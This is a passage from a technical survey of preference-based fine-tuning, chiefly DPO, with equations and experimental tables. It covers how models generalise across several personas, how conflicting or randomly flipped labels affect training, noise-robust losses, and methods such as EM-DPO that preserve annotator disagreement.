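They then fine-tuned models with DPO on randomly chosen personas, training on 90% of each persona's statements and testing on the rest. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas at once, and its margins grew more slowly with more personas, on both training and test statements. This happened whether they trained only the last layer or the whole model. They trained Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B on up to eight personas.

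| Personas | Mistral-7B, test error | Mistral-7B, training margin | Qwen3-8B, test error | Qwen3-8B, training margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 1.99 | 0.0% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.87 | 2.7% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.85 | 9.8% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 5.6% | 1.73 | 18.3% | 0.23 |

For a fixed $Q$, the error bound is proportional to $K$, so Im and Li fitted a straight line to the test error against the number of personas. The fit was close, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for Llama, 0.95 for Mistral and 0.99 for Qwen (1 would be perfect). But more than one curve can fit four points well. Fitting the Mistral and Qwen errors to the logarithm of $K$ instead gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for both, slightly better than the straight line for Mistral but worse for Qwen.

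These experiments test the direction of the effect, not the bound. With about 450 training statements per cluster, the bound is above 1,800% even for one persona. Mistral's average margins also exceeded 1.1, the highest value at which the theorem applies. Every persona used the same two answers, so in the larger runs each one shared its answer tokens with more personas than the theorem allows. This probably did little harm because the "Yes" and "No" statements were balanced.

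The rise in test error could have other causes too. Im and Li drew a fresh set of personas for each $K$, so the sets of eight may have contained harder personas. They also compared margins after equal numbers of training steps, so each persona got less training when $K$ was larger. Qwen's falling training margin suggests that this mattered. Training for longer might have removed some errors.

### Opposed labels on similar prompts

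The model that learned eight personas was trained to express politically conservative views, support for gun rights and a desire to be more creative, among other things. No two labels contradicted each other, so the theorem covers many different values that one person could hold at once. When values conflict, the same prompt or similar prompts get opposed labels, and the margin equation can show the effect.

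Take $Q$ prompts that the model represents in nearly the same way, with similarity $s$, and suppose a share $p$ of the labels prefers A to B while the rest prefer B to A. If $r$ is the margin of A over B, it is $-r$ for the people who chose B. Their examples have a shared-response factor of −2, so

$$\tau\,\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{2\beta^2 sQ}{N}\big[p\,\sigma(-r) - (1-p)\,\sigma(r)\big] = \frac{2\beta^2 sQ}{N}\big[p - \sigma(r)\big]$$

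At the start, $\sigma(r)$ is one half, and training pushes the model towards A in proportion to the majority's lead, as it would if all the labels were on one prompt. The margin $r$ stops growing when $\sigma(r) = p$, which is also the DPO optimum for a single prompt. The model also favours the majority's choice on new prompts of the same kind.

The error on new labels from a 60:40 population therefore can't fall below 40%, however large $Q$ is. Im and Li's bound falls towards zero as $Q$ grows, so it can't hold for such data.

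More data still helps to establish which side is the majority. With a 60:40 split, about 130 labels on similar prompts are enough for the majority in the sample to match the true majority 99% of the time. With a 51:49 split, it takes about 13,500. Labelling errors cancel correct labels just as minority labels cancel majority ones. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a noise level of 10% cut DPO's final margin on one set of mathematics problems from 465 to 44.

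Im and Li recommend collecting data evenly across groups with different values. For separate values, this follows from the equation, since the margin for a value with a tenth of the examples grows about a tenth as fast. But for opposed groups, equal numbers of labels on the same prompts cancel out, so the model would keep the reference model's preferences, which might already favour one side.

Their analysis extends to other paired losses if $-f'(r)$ replaces the DPO weight $\sigma(-r)$, where $f$ is the loss as a function of the margin. In all three cases below, a 60:40 split in preferences makes the initial push a fifth as strong as it would be with unanimous preferences, but the losses differ in where the margin settles.

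| Loss | Final margin, 51:49 split | Final margin, 60:40 split |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| IPO | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| SLiC, with a reference model | 1 | 1 |

SLiC ends with the same margin for a bare majority as for a unanimous population. The weight it gives each comparison doesn't shrink gradually as the margin grows, so the majority keeps increasing the margin until it reaches the target of 1.

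Labels cancel only to the extent that the model represents the prompts alike. Suppose newcomers tend to ask "I'm new to this, what is gradient descent?" and mathematics students ask about it in the language of their course. Let $s_{\text{same}}$ be the similarity of two prompts from the same group and $s_{\text{cross}}$ the similarity of prompts from different groups. At the start of training, the minority's margin on its own prompts rises if

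$$\frac{s_{\text{cross}}}{s_{\text{same}}} < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The similarity across groups has to be less than two-thirds of the similarity within them for a 60:40 split, and less than a ninth for a 90:10 split. With further training, a weaker clue may be enough, because DPO gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong. This also explains why a model can learn two opposed attitudes when the prompt specifies which one to adopt.

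The closest experimental check is a survey experiment by Yao and colleagues, in which DPO's margins rose for the majority's opinion and fell for the minority's. They write that the loss terms for opposed preferences can "offset each other". They produced about 18,000 pairs for the United States by rewording 469 questions in several styles, so many test prompts were probably new wordings of training questions. The equation predicts the result they found for such similar prompts. Because the rejected answers were random, the experiment tests the mechanism but not how strongly it acts in ordinary preference data.

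### Longer answers and unfamiliar prompts

The shared-response factor depends on whether responses share tokens, not on whether they have similar meanings. In the single-token theory, "Yes" and "Sure" are unrelated, so learning to prefer "Yes" to "No" has no effect on a pair that contains neither word. Real responses have many tokens, and the embedding at each position depends on the words before it. Im and Li also derive an equation for this case. It still contains the similarity of embeddings, but it adds terms that depend on the model's current probabilities, and they don't obtain an error bound from it.

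Dependence on particular words seems to be a problem in practice. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the margin that DPO learns with a separate reward model that scores responses from their embeddings. Both can be trained with the same data, loss and starting model. The DPO-style scorer relied more on superficial cues from individual tokens and generalised worse, especially to unfamiliar data. Lin and colleagues had found the same gap in accuracy on pairs from other datasets. Im and Li's theorem doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that new prompts come from the same clusters as the training prompts.

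A positive margin may also leave the model's answer unchanged. Im and Li point out that if no margin exceeds $\ln 3$, training cannot reverse a ranking in which the reference model made the rejected response more than $3^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the preferred one. The value of $3^{1/\beta}$ is 9 for $\beta = 0.5$ and about 59,000 for $\beta = 0.1$.

A model's output can get worse even while its margin accuracy steadily improves. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) trained a model on HH-RLHF and measured both as the model drifted from the reference model. With DPO, accuracy on unseen pairs kept rising, but the win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. With GRPO, the learned reward and the win rate rose together throughout the tested range. When drift was small, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO for the same amount of drift. An error bound like Im and Li's would not reveal DPO's later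 decline, because the margins it covers were still improving.

### The missing counterpart for preferred-only training

No equivalent theorem for preferred-only training on many values appears to exist. Its margin equation is easy to derive under the same simplifications. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, every pair compares them, and a share $p$ of people prefers A. On a new prompt similar to $Q$ training prompts,

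$$\tau\,\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{2sQ}{N}\big[p - \pi(A)\big]$$

where $\pi(A)$ is the model's current probability of answering A. Opposed labels partly cancel here as well, but training stops when the model's own probability reaches $p$. The DPO push depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model. The preferred-only push depends on how far the model is from the population.

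This makes a large difference if the reference model already favours the majority, for example if it answers A 80% of the time and 60% of people prefer A.

| At the optimum | Preferred-only | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 60% | 85.7% | 99.6% |
| Reward margin of A over B | negative | positive | positive |
| Margin accuracy on new labels | 40% | 60% | 60% |

A model trained only on preferred responses matches the population exactly on the new prompts, yet its margin accuracy is below 50%. A theorem about how well this training generalises should therefore bound the distance between the distribution of the model's answers and the distribution of preferred responses, rather than the margin error.

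*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives a general bound on that kind of distance for models trained to imitate sequences with the usual log loss. Part of the error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. Another part remains if no available model can reproduce the source exactly, and the bound on this part grows with the length of the sequence. Such a bound still applies when people disagree, since a divided population still produces a definite distribution of preferred responses. However, the result doesn't include clusters or values, so it doesn't show how the error on one value changes when a developer adds another.

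Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others, for both supervised and preference training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes out their formula for the effect of a single training step, which combines the similarity of two prompts with the gap between the model's current prediction and the target. The paper applies the formula only to the first token of a response, because later tokens complicate the analysis. Turning the formula into an error bound would require tracking the model's changing probabilities throughout training.

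Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) give the closest pair of matching theorems in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. In their setting, a model writes a draft and a user edits it. A developer can then train the model to imitate the edited versions or run DPO with each edited version preferred to its draft. They prove that imitation can leave an error that more data won't remove, because users may improve a draft without making it ideal. This error is larger if users rarely produce the ideal version and the original model is far from it. The DPO theorem has no such error, but it requires more examples when the training drafts and edits poorly cover the responses that other models might give.

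The test used another language model to simulate the user. Thorough users edited drafts to satisfy all their preferences, while partial users attended to only some of them. The table shows how much editing a thorough user still had to do after training, relative to response length, so lower is better.

| Task and source of training edits | Before training | Imitating the edits | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
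| Summaries, thorough user | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Summaries, partial user | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Emails, thorough user | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Emails, partial user | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

DPO did better when the training edits were partial, as the theory predicts. With thorough edits, the result depended on the task, and DPO made the summaries worse than they were before training. DPO also tended to produce repetitive text, which the researchers trimmed from every method's output.

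The simulated user preferred different styles for articles from different domains, and the model had to infer the domain from the article. This setup resembles Im and Li's variety of values, with each preference tied to its own kind of prompt. The theorems assume a single pattern of editing and one ideal response to each prompt, so they don't cover two users who would edit the same draft in opposite directions.

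## Transfer to new prompts when labels are wrong or inconsistent

Im and Li's paper on noisy feedback similarly models prompts as clusters of embeddings, but it covers one value at a time, and some of the labels are wrong. Each pair has a right answer, unlike when preferences conflict, so we can ask how much extra data it takes to recover that answer.

### Random flips and uncertain choices

Im and Li's first noise model is random flips at a fixed rate $\epsilon$. In their second, the chance of a correct label depends on how far apart the responses are in true score $r^*$:

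$$P(\text{correct label}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r^*(y_w) - r^*(y_l)}{\omega}\right)$$

A larger $\omega$ means annotators are less certain. With $\omega = 1$, annotators label a pair correctly 88% of the time when the scores differ by two points, and 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2. With $\omega = 4$, these rates fall to 62% and 51%. Im and Li convert each $\omega$ into an equivalent flip rate, so one theorem covers both models with small adjustments.

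The training prompts are again statements whose preferred answer is "Yes" or "No". The embeddings of each kind of prompt spread around their own average direction on a sphere, and the concentration $\gamma$ is high when they cluster tightly. "Separation" here means the angle between the two average directions. It measures how far apart prompts with opposite right answers are, not how different the two responses in a pair are.

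### How many labels it takes to outvote the errors

Suppose there are $N$ labelled pairs and the embeddings have $d$ dimensions. If training is short and the angle is large enough, the theorem applies whenever

$$\epsilon \le \frac12 - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

and then, with high probability, the share of new pairs with a margin of zero or less is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

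where $C$ and $c$ are constants. The flip rate appears in the condition but not in the bound. As long as the flips stay below the threshold, the guarantee is as good as with clean labels. Concentration matters a great deal. With 512 dimensions and leaving out the constant $c$, the bound is 47% at $\gamma = 1/8$, 6% at $\gamma = 1/4$ and about 0.004% at $\gamma = 1/2$.

Rearranging the condition gives the amount of data:

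$$\frac{N}{\log N} \;\ge\; 4C^2\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\right)^2\frac{1}{(1-2\epsilon)^2}$$

With 10% of labels flipped, $1-2\epsilon$ is 0.8. With 40% flipped, it is 0.2, a quarter as large, so the data requirement rises by a factor of $4^2 = 16$, or slightly more because of the logarithm. A developer who needed 2,000 pairs at 10% would need at least 32,000 at 40%.

The square comes from how random errors add up. Among 100 labels, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 80 on average at a 10% flip rate, and by 20 at 40%. The random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of the number of labels, so a lead a quarter as large needs 16 times as many labels to stand out equally well. This rule describes how a sufficient number of labels scales, and the increase can be larger in particular cases. Getting the majority label on a single prompt right 99% of the time, for example,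 takes 5 labels at a 10% flip rate and about 130 at 40%, a 26-fold increase.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor differently. It modifies the DPO loss to account for a known flip rate $\epsilon$, then bounds how far the trained model's average reward falls below the best possible. This method needs roughly $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many samples as DPO on clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

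Im and Li's result depends on stopping training early, before DPO gives much extra weight to labels that conflict with the model's predictions, including the wrong ones. With longer training, a large model can also memorise individual wrong labels.

### Two behaviours and three models

Im and Li tested the theory on two behaviours from Anthropic's persona data, "desire to remove safety precautions" and "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between agents who cannot communicate and can only reason about each other). They flipped 0 to 50% of the training labels in steps of five percentage points, trained for two passes with DPO, IPO or SLiC, and averaged ten runs. They tested on the 10% of each behaviour's statements held out from training, so the test prompts were new statements about the same behaviour.

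The table shows the distance between the average embeddings of the two kinds of statement before training.

| Model | Removing safety precautions | Acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

Accuracy on safety precautions began an almost straight decline towards 50% at a much lower flip rate than accuracy on acausal trades. For both behaviours, the instruction-tuned model was the most robust to flipped labels and the smallest model the least, which matches the order of the distances. The theorem predicts this shape, with accuracy staying flat while the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones, then falling in a nearly straight line as the flip rate approaches one half.

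The ordering is suggestive, but two behaviours and three models can't show that separation is the cause. The models also differ in size and training, and either could affect how easily they learn a behaviour. The measured distances are small. Embeddings in Llama-3.1-8B had an average length of about 140. If the distances in the table are on the same scale, the two average directions are only about 2 degrees apart for safety precautions and 8 for acausal trades, whereas the theorem requires a "sufficiently large" angle. Im and Li advise measuring separation before training and using a noise-robust loss if it is low. This is easy to do, but they didn't test whether it leads to better choices.

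### How robust losses treat a contradicting label

Let $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ be the DPO loss on a pair with reward margin $z$. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell adapted to DPO under the name cDPO, treats each label as if it had a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong:

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z) + \epsilon\,\ell(-z)$$

The loss now rises again if the margin gets too large, so the model never becomes completely confident in any label. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' method, rDPO, changes the sign of the second term and rescales:

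$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z) - \epsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips at rate $\epsilon$, the $\ell(-z)$ terms cancel and what remains is exactly the DPO loss on the clean label. Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, doesn't need an estimate of the flip rate. Its loss is

$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell(z)/\beta'}\big]$$

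With the default $\beta' = 1$, the expression inside the average is $\sigma(z)$, so Dr. DPO maximises the average probability of the annotators' choices, while DPO maximises the average logarithm of that probability. A label that contradicts a confident prediction therefore incurs a severe penalty under DPO but not under Dr. DPO.

Each loss multiplies the usual DPO update by a different weight.

| Loss | Weight on a pair with margin $z$ |
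|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma(-z)$ |
| Label smoothing | $\sigma(-z) - \epsilon$ |
| rDPO | $\sigma(-z) + \epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$ |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | proportional to $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$ |

None of these losses has information about which labels are wrong. rDPO adds the same amount to the gradient weight of every pair, flipped or not, and relies on most labels being correct. With $\epsilon = 0.4$ it adds 2, so the first updates are five times as strong as DPO's. Dr. DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the model has no clear preference and very little to pairs where the model strongly prefers the response labelled worse, which works if the model has already learned the right pattern.

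### Flipped labels in real datasets

In 2024, Gao and colleagues published the first systematic study of flipped preference labels in language-model training. They trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on summaries and dialogue, treating a larger reward model's labels as correct. They compared random flips, labels that become uncertain when scores are close, and labels from a reward model with random errors in its scores. At equal error rates, all three harmed performance by similar amounts. Trained models still outperformed their starting point when 45% of labels were wrong, but not when 50% were.

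Later papers often cite this study's finding that ten more points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. *ROPO* (2024) uses it to show how badly noise affects DPO. The drop occurred only above 40% noise. Below 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. This pattern fits the theory, in which performance declines slowly and then steeply. Raising $\beta$ to keep the model closer to its reference didn't help, and Wu and colleagues found that lowering $\beta$ didn't restore performance either.

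Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, compared the robust losses on newer models. Up to a constant, their own loss, UDPO, is $-\log[(1-\epsilon)\sigma(z) + \epsilon\,\sigma(-z)]$, which is the negative log-probability of the recorded label if labels flip at rate $\epsilon$. The table shows win rates for Llama-3.2-3B against a model trained only on preferred responses, as judged by GPT-5. HH is the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts.

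| Loss | HH, 0% flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

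DPO lost about 16 points on both datasets as the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%. Label smoothing made little difference, while rDPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO kept most of their performance. Small gaps between those three methods mean little, since IPO's win rate on HH rose by almost four points when 20% of the labels were flipped.

The flip rates in the table include only the flips the researchers added. If a quarter of the original labels already went against the majority, adding 40% random flips would bring that share to 45%, because the factors $1-2\epsilon$ multiply ($0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$).

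Robust losses often win even when no labels have been deliberately flipped. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of errors in the original data. Minority preferences would produce the same result if the judge shares the majority's taste, and so would a loss that trains better regardless of label noise. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to consider the last explanation. It reweights pairs by how reliable their labels seem. With 10, 20 and 30% of labels flipped, its models beat DPO trained on clean labels 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of the time. Removing the effect of the flips could at best match training on clean labels, so some of the advantage must have another source.

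In safety training, *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) found that DPO's win rate was markedly lower with 40% of preference labels flipped than with none. The drop was smaller for existing robust variants. The most robust method tested used a separate reward model that the flipped labels hadn't affected, so it had information about the right answers that the other methods lacked.

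### Flips that follow a pattern

All of these experiments spread the errors at random or concentrate them on close calls. *RE-PO* lists inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and low-effort or adversarial feedback among the causes of real errors, and most of these would affect some kinds of prompt more than others. For example, an annotator who knows little mathematics will make more mistakes on proofs than on recipes.

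Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random label flips with flips that depend on response length and always favour the shorter response. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and measured accuracy on unseen pairs.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
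| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 51.7 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 54.3 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 |

Dr. DPO beat DPO at every rate of random flips. When the flips depended on length, it did worse than both DPO and chance at rates of 20% and above. The likely cause is its weighting, which discounts labels that contradict what the model has learned. Flips that all favour shorter responses teach the model that shorter is better, so Dr. DPO then discounts the correct labels that favour longer ones.

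The size of the drop is plausible too. Suppose 55% of the original labels favour the longer response, and flips change 40% of all labels from longer to shorter. The shorter response then wins in 85% of training pairs, and a model that learned only to prefer shorter responses would match 45% of the original labels.

Cho and colleagues' own method, GAPO, reached 58.3% with 20% length-dependent flips but only tied with DPO with 40%. GAPO nudges the model in a direction that reduces the average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins shrink most. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, 30% of the pairs in the most heavily discounted fifth had flipped labels, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The other 70% had unaltered labels.

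*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also made flips depend on the pair. A small model used features such as response length to give each pair a flip probability, and the researchers flipped the labels of pairs above a threshold. Their method, FA-DPO, uses UDPO's formula but learns a separate $\epsilon$ for each pair. These are the results for Pythia-1B, with win rates against the model before preference training.

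| Dataset and loss | Margin accuracy, 0% flips | Margin accuracy, 40% | Win rate, 0% | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 68.2 | 51.9 | 67.0 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback, rDPO | 70.1 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 57.8 |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 73.1 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 69.8 |
| HH Golden, DPO | 98.9 | 58.6 | 87.0 | 26.9 |
| HH Golden, rDPO | 96.8 | 56.8 | 77.3 | 54.1 |
| HH Golden, FA-DPO | 99.6 | 98.8 | 88.7 | 78.6 |

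At a 40% flip rate, rDPO's margin accuracy was below plain DPO's on both datasets. This would be expected if flips outnumber correct labels on some kinds of pair, since rDPO then pushes harder in the wrong direction. FA-DPO did far better, but it had an advantage because its noise model used response length, one of the features that determined the flips.

Margin accuracy predicted win rate poorly in these experiments. On UltraFeedback, DPO's accuracy fell almost to chance while its win rate barely changed. On HH Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but its win rate fell from 87% to 34%. An error bound like Im and Li's applies to margin accuracy, so it would not have predicted that fall in win rate.

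Im and Li remark that their theorem should still apply if flip rates vary between pairs, with $\epsilon$ as the average rate. That seems safe only if the variation is unrelated to the prompts' content. An average of 20% could mean that a fifth of labels are wrong on every topic, or that 60% are wrong on a third of topics and none on the rest. In the second case, most labels on the affected topics are wrong, so collecting more labels on those topics makes the model favour the wrong answer more strongly.

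### Preferred-only training on flipped labels

Tests that flip labels under preferred-only training seem to be rare. Wu and colleagues came closest when they mixed rejected responses into the supervised stage before DPO. For supervised training this amounts to flipping labels, because a flip turns the rejected response into the target. They then ran DPO on unaltered pairs. The more rejected responses the supervised stage contained, the smaller the best $\beta$ for DPO, so a model with a worse starting point needed to move further from it. Because they measured the result only after DPO, the experiment shows that DPO can repair some of the damage but not how large the damage was.

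The target distribution from earlier implies that, when both responses come from the model being trained, randomly flipping a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels mixes the clean target with the original model. The gain in win rate over 50% should therefore be proportional to $1-2\epsilon$. The best possible win rate of 66.7% would fall to 60% with 20% of labels flipped and to 53.3% with 40%.

If a model starts out giving A and B equally often and everyone prefers A, preferred-only training with 40% of labels flipped brings it to 55% A, compared with 75% with clean labels, and more data wouldn't close that gap. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ still reaches 98.3% with the same flips, because a small $\beta$ magnifies whatever margin they leave. In this setting, preferred-only training is therefore more sensitive to a moderate rate of random errors, though at worst they leave the model where it started.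 When the responses come from other models, flips can leave the model worse than it started by giving it poor responses to imitate. No experiment here tests these predictions directly.

### Noise corrections applied to conflict

When each comparison has only one label, a 60:40 split in preferences looks the same as 40% random errors. Im and Li's theorem therefore also applies to conflicting preferences, if "error" means disagreement with the majority. With 25 times the data that would be needed if everyone agreed, the model can learn the majority's choice on nearly every new prompt of the same kind, though 40% of people will still disagree with that choice.

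For a prompt with a 60:40 split, we can work out where training with each loss would end given unlimited data. The second column is the probability that a person chooses A, calculated from the trained model with the Bradley–Terry formula. The last column is how often the trained model would answer A if it gave A and B equally often before training.

| Loss | Implied preference for A | A in the output, β = 0.1 |
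|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.4 | 52% | 69.0% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 58% | 96.2% |
| DPO | 60% | 98.3% |
| rDPO or UDPO, ε = 0.1 | 62.5% | 99.4% |
| rDPO or UDPO, ε = 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% | 100% |

The corrections that did best on flipped labels would eliminate the minority's answer. For rDPO and UDPO, the majority answer's probability is $(0.6-\epsilon)/(1-2\epsilon)$, which equals 1 when $\epsilon = 0.4$. Dr. DPO with its default setting would eliminate the minority's answer for any majority, even 51:49, because the average probability of the annotators' choices is highest when the model always picks the larger group's answer. Label smoothing, which did worst in the flip experiments, leaves the most probability on the minority's answer.

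Wang and colleagues point out that UDPO still finds the right answer if the developer sets $\epsilon$ higher than the true flip rate, so they recommend a high setting. Their proof assumes that everyone would prefer the same response in each pair if no labels were wrong. Without that assumption, a higher $\epsilon$ also overrides the preferences of larger minorities. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, UDPO treats every majority of 60% or more as unanimous.

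The flip experiments couldn't reveal this harm, because they score models against the original labels or with a single judge. If the altered labels in the length experiment came from people who really do prefer short answers, Dr. DPO's accuracy of 44.9% would mean that it had learned one group's preference at the expense of the other's. Such a split is plausible, because length was the most common source of disagreement in the datasets that recorded individual judgements.

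Disagreement also clusters by topic, which a single flip rate can't represent. Suppose nine-tenths of prompts are factual, with 5% labelling errors, and one-tenth ask for explanations on which people split 60:40 over length. Overall, 8.5% of labels go against the majority. With $\epsilon = 0.085$, UDPO would correct for the errors on the factual prompts but change little on the divided ones, raising the implied preference for the majority's choice from 60% to 62%. A method that estimated a separate rate for each kind of prompt could assign 5% to the factual ones and 40% to the others. Those rates would describe more accurately where labels depart from the majority, but using them would eliminate the minority's preferred length entirely.

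## Methods that keep disagreement in the training signal

A developer who treats contrary labels as errors can exclude a minority's preferences from training, but treating them all as sincere can train the model on annotators' mistakes. Anonymous preference pairs don't contain the information needed to choose between these approaches.

### The limit of anonymous pairs

In the running example, 60% of people rank three responses A, C, B and 40% rank them B, C, A. Single anonymous labels from this population look the same as labels from one where everyone ranks the responses A, C, B but gets 40% of comparisons wrong, so changing the loss function or collecting more of these labels cannot distinguish the two populations.

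Complete rankings can distinguish a population whose members disagree from one whose members make errors. Suppose people in the error-prone population rank the responses by comparing two at a time and start again if their answers form a cycle.

| Ranking, best to worst | Two groups, no errors | One group, 40% errors |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 60% | 28% |
| A, B, C | 0% | 19% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 19% |
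| C, B, A | 0% | 13% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 13% |
| B, C, A | 40% | 8% |

Nobody in the divided population puts C first, but almost a third of the error-prone population does. The percentages depend on how people make mistakes, and some mistakes would still look like disagreement. If everyone agreed but 40% read the ranking scale upside down, their rankings would look exactly like those of the divided population.

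Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) state the limit more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights $w$ vary between people. If half the population has weights $w$ and the other half $-w$, every comparison splits 50:50 on average, because $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$. This is the same split that guessing would produce, so $w$ cannot be recovered from the data.

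Choices among three responses can reveal disagreement that cancels out in pairwise comparisons. Suppose half the population scores responses A, B and C at 2, −2 and 0, and the other half scores them at −2, 2 and 0. Every pair splits evenly, but when people choose among all three, they pick C only 12% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone chose at random.

Using a theorem from econometrics, Chidambaram and colleagues show that one choice from three or more responses per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people. The theorem has several conditions:

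- Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model extended to three or more options, with scores that are weighted sums of known features.
- The features vary freely over a range that includes zero.
- People's weights are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages to determine it, which is true of a normal distribution.

The theorem supports collecting three-way choices but doesn't guarantee that they will reveal every group, because a language model's developers don't have a short list of known features. Many varied pairwise choices from the same person can also identify that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

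Repeating a comparison gives a more direct test for conflict. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, define persistent disagreement $\tau$ as the variance between people in their average answer, with the two choices coded as +1 and −1. They prove that

$$\tau = 2\,\big(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}}\big)$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two people disagree on a pair and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. In both example populations, two people disagree 48% of the time. In the divided one nobody contradicts themselves, so $\tau$ is 0.96. In the error-prone one people contradict themselves 48% of the time as well, so $\tau$ is zero. The formula requires a person's two answers to be independent apart from their taste, so someone who remembers an earlier mistake and repeats it will look as if they hold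 a settled preference.

A third explanation for a split is that people had no preference but the form made them choose. With a 60:40 split, up to 80% of the answers could be forced guesses. Researchers can find out how many are only by offering a "no preference" option. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues needed both repeats and this option to decide reliably whether to filter out the disagreement, personalise the model or ask for more information. With anonymous pairs alone, their decisions were little better than chance.

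Measuring this for individual pairs can take many comparisons. At the simulation's thresholds, the paper's guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated comparisons of a single pair for 95% confidence in the right decision. The guarantee is conservative, since the simulations used at most 64 per pair, but a developer would probably still have to pool similar pairs.

### Separate models for hidden types

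Chidambaram and colleagues use their result in EM-DPO, which sorts annotators into types and trains a model for each. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting data from several unlabelled groups. The developer chooses the number of types and starts with that many copies of the reference model. The algorithm then alternates between two steps. It estimates the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$,

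$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j)}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j)}$$

where $\eta_k$ is the type's estimated share of the population and $P_k$ is the probability that its model gives to each of the annotator's choices. It then trains every copy with DPO, weighting each annotator's labels by $\gamma_{i,k}$.

Annotators can be sorted into types with much more certainty when each person provides several labels. Suppose there are two equally common types, and each type's model assigns a probability of 80% to choices typical of that type and 20% to choices typical of the other. One choice identifies an annotator's type with 80% confidence, and three choices typical of the same type raise this to 98.5%.

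In one test, the researchers simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and gave each person a single choice between phrases. The table shows accuracy on test pairs.

| Personality | Ordinary DPO | EM-DPO, pairs | EM-DPO, choices from three | DPO with known personalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
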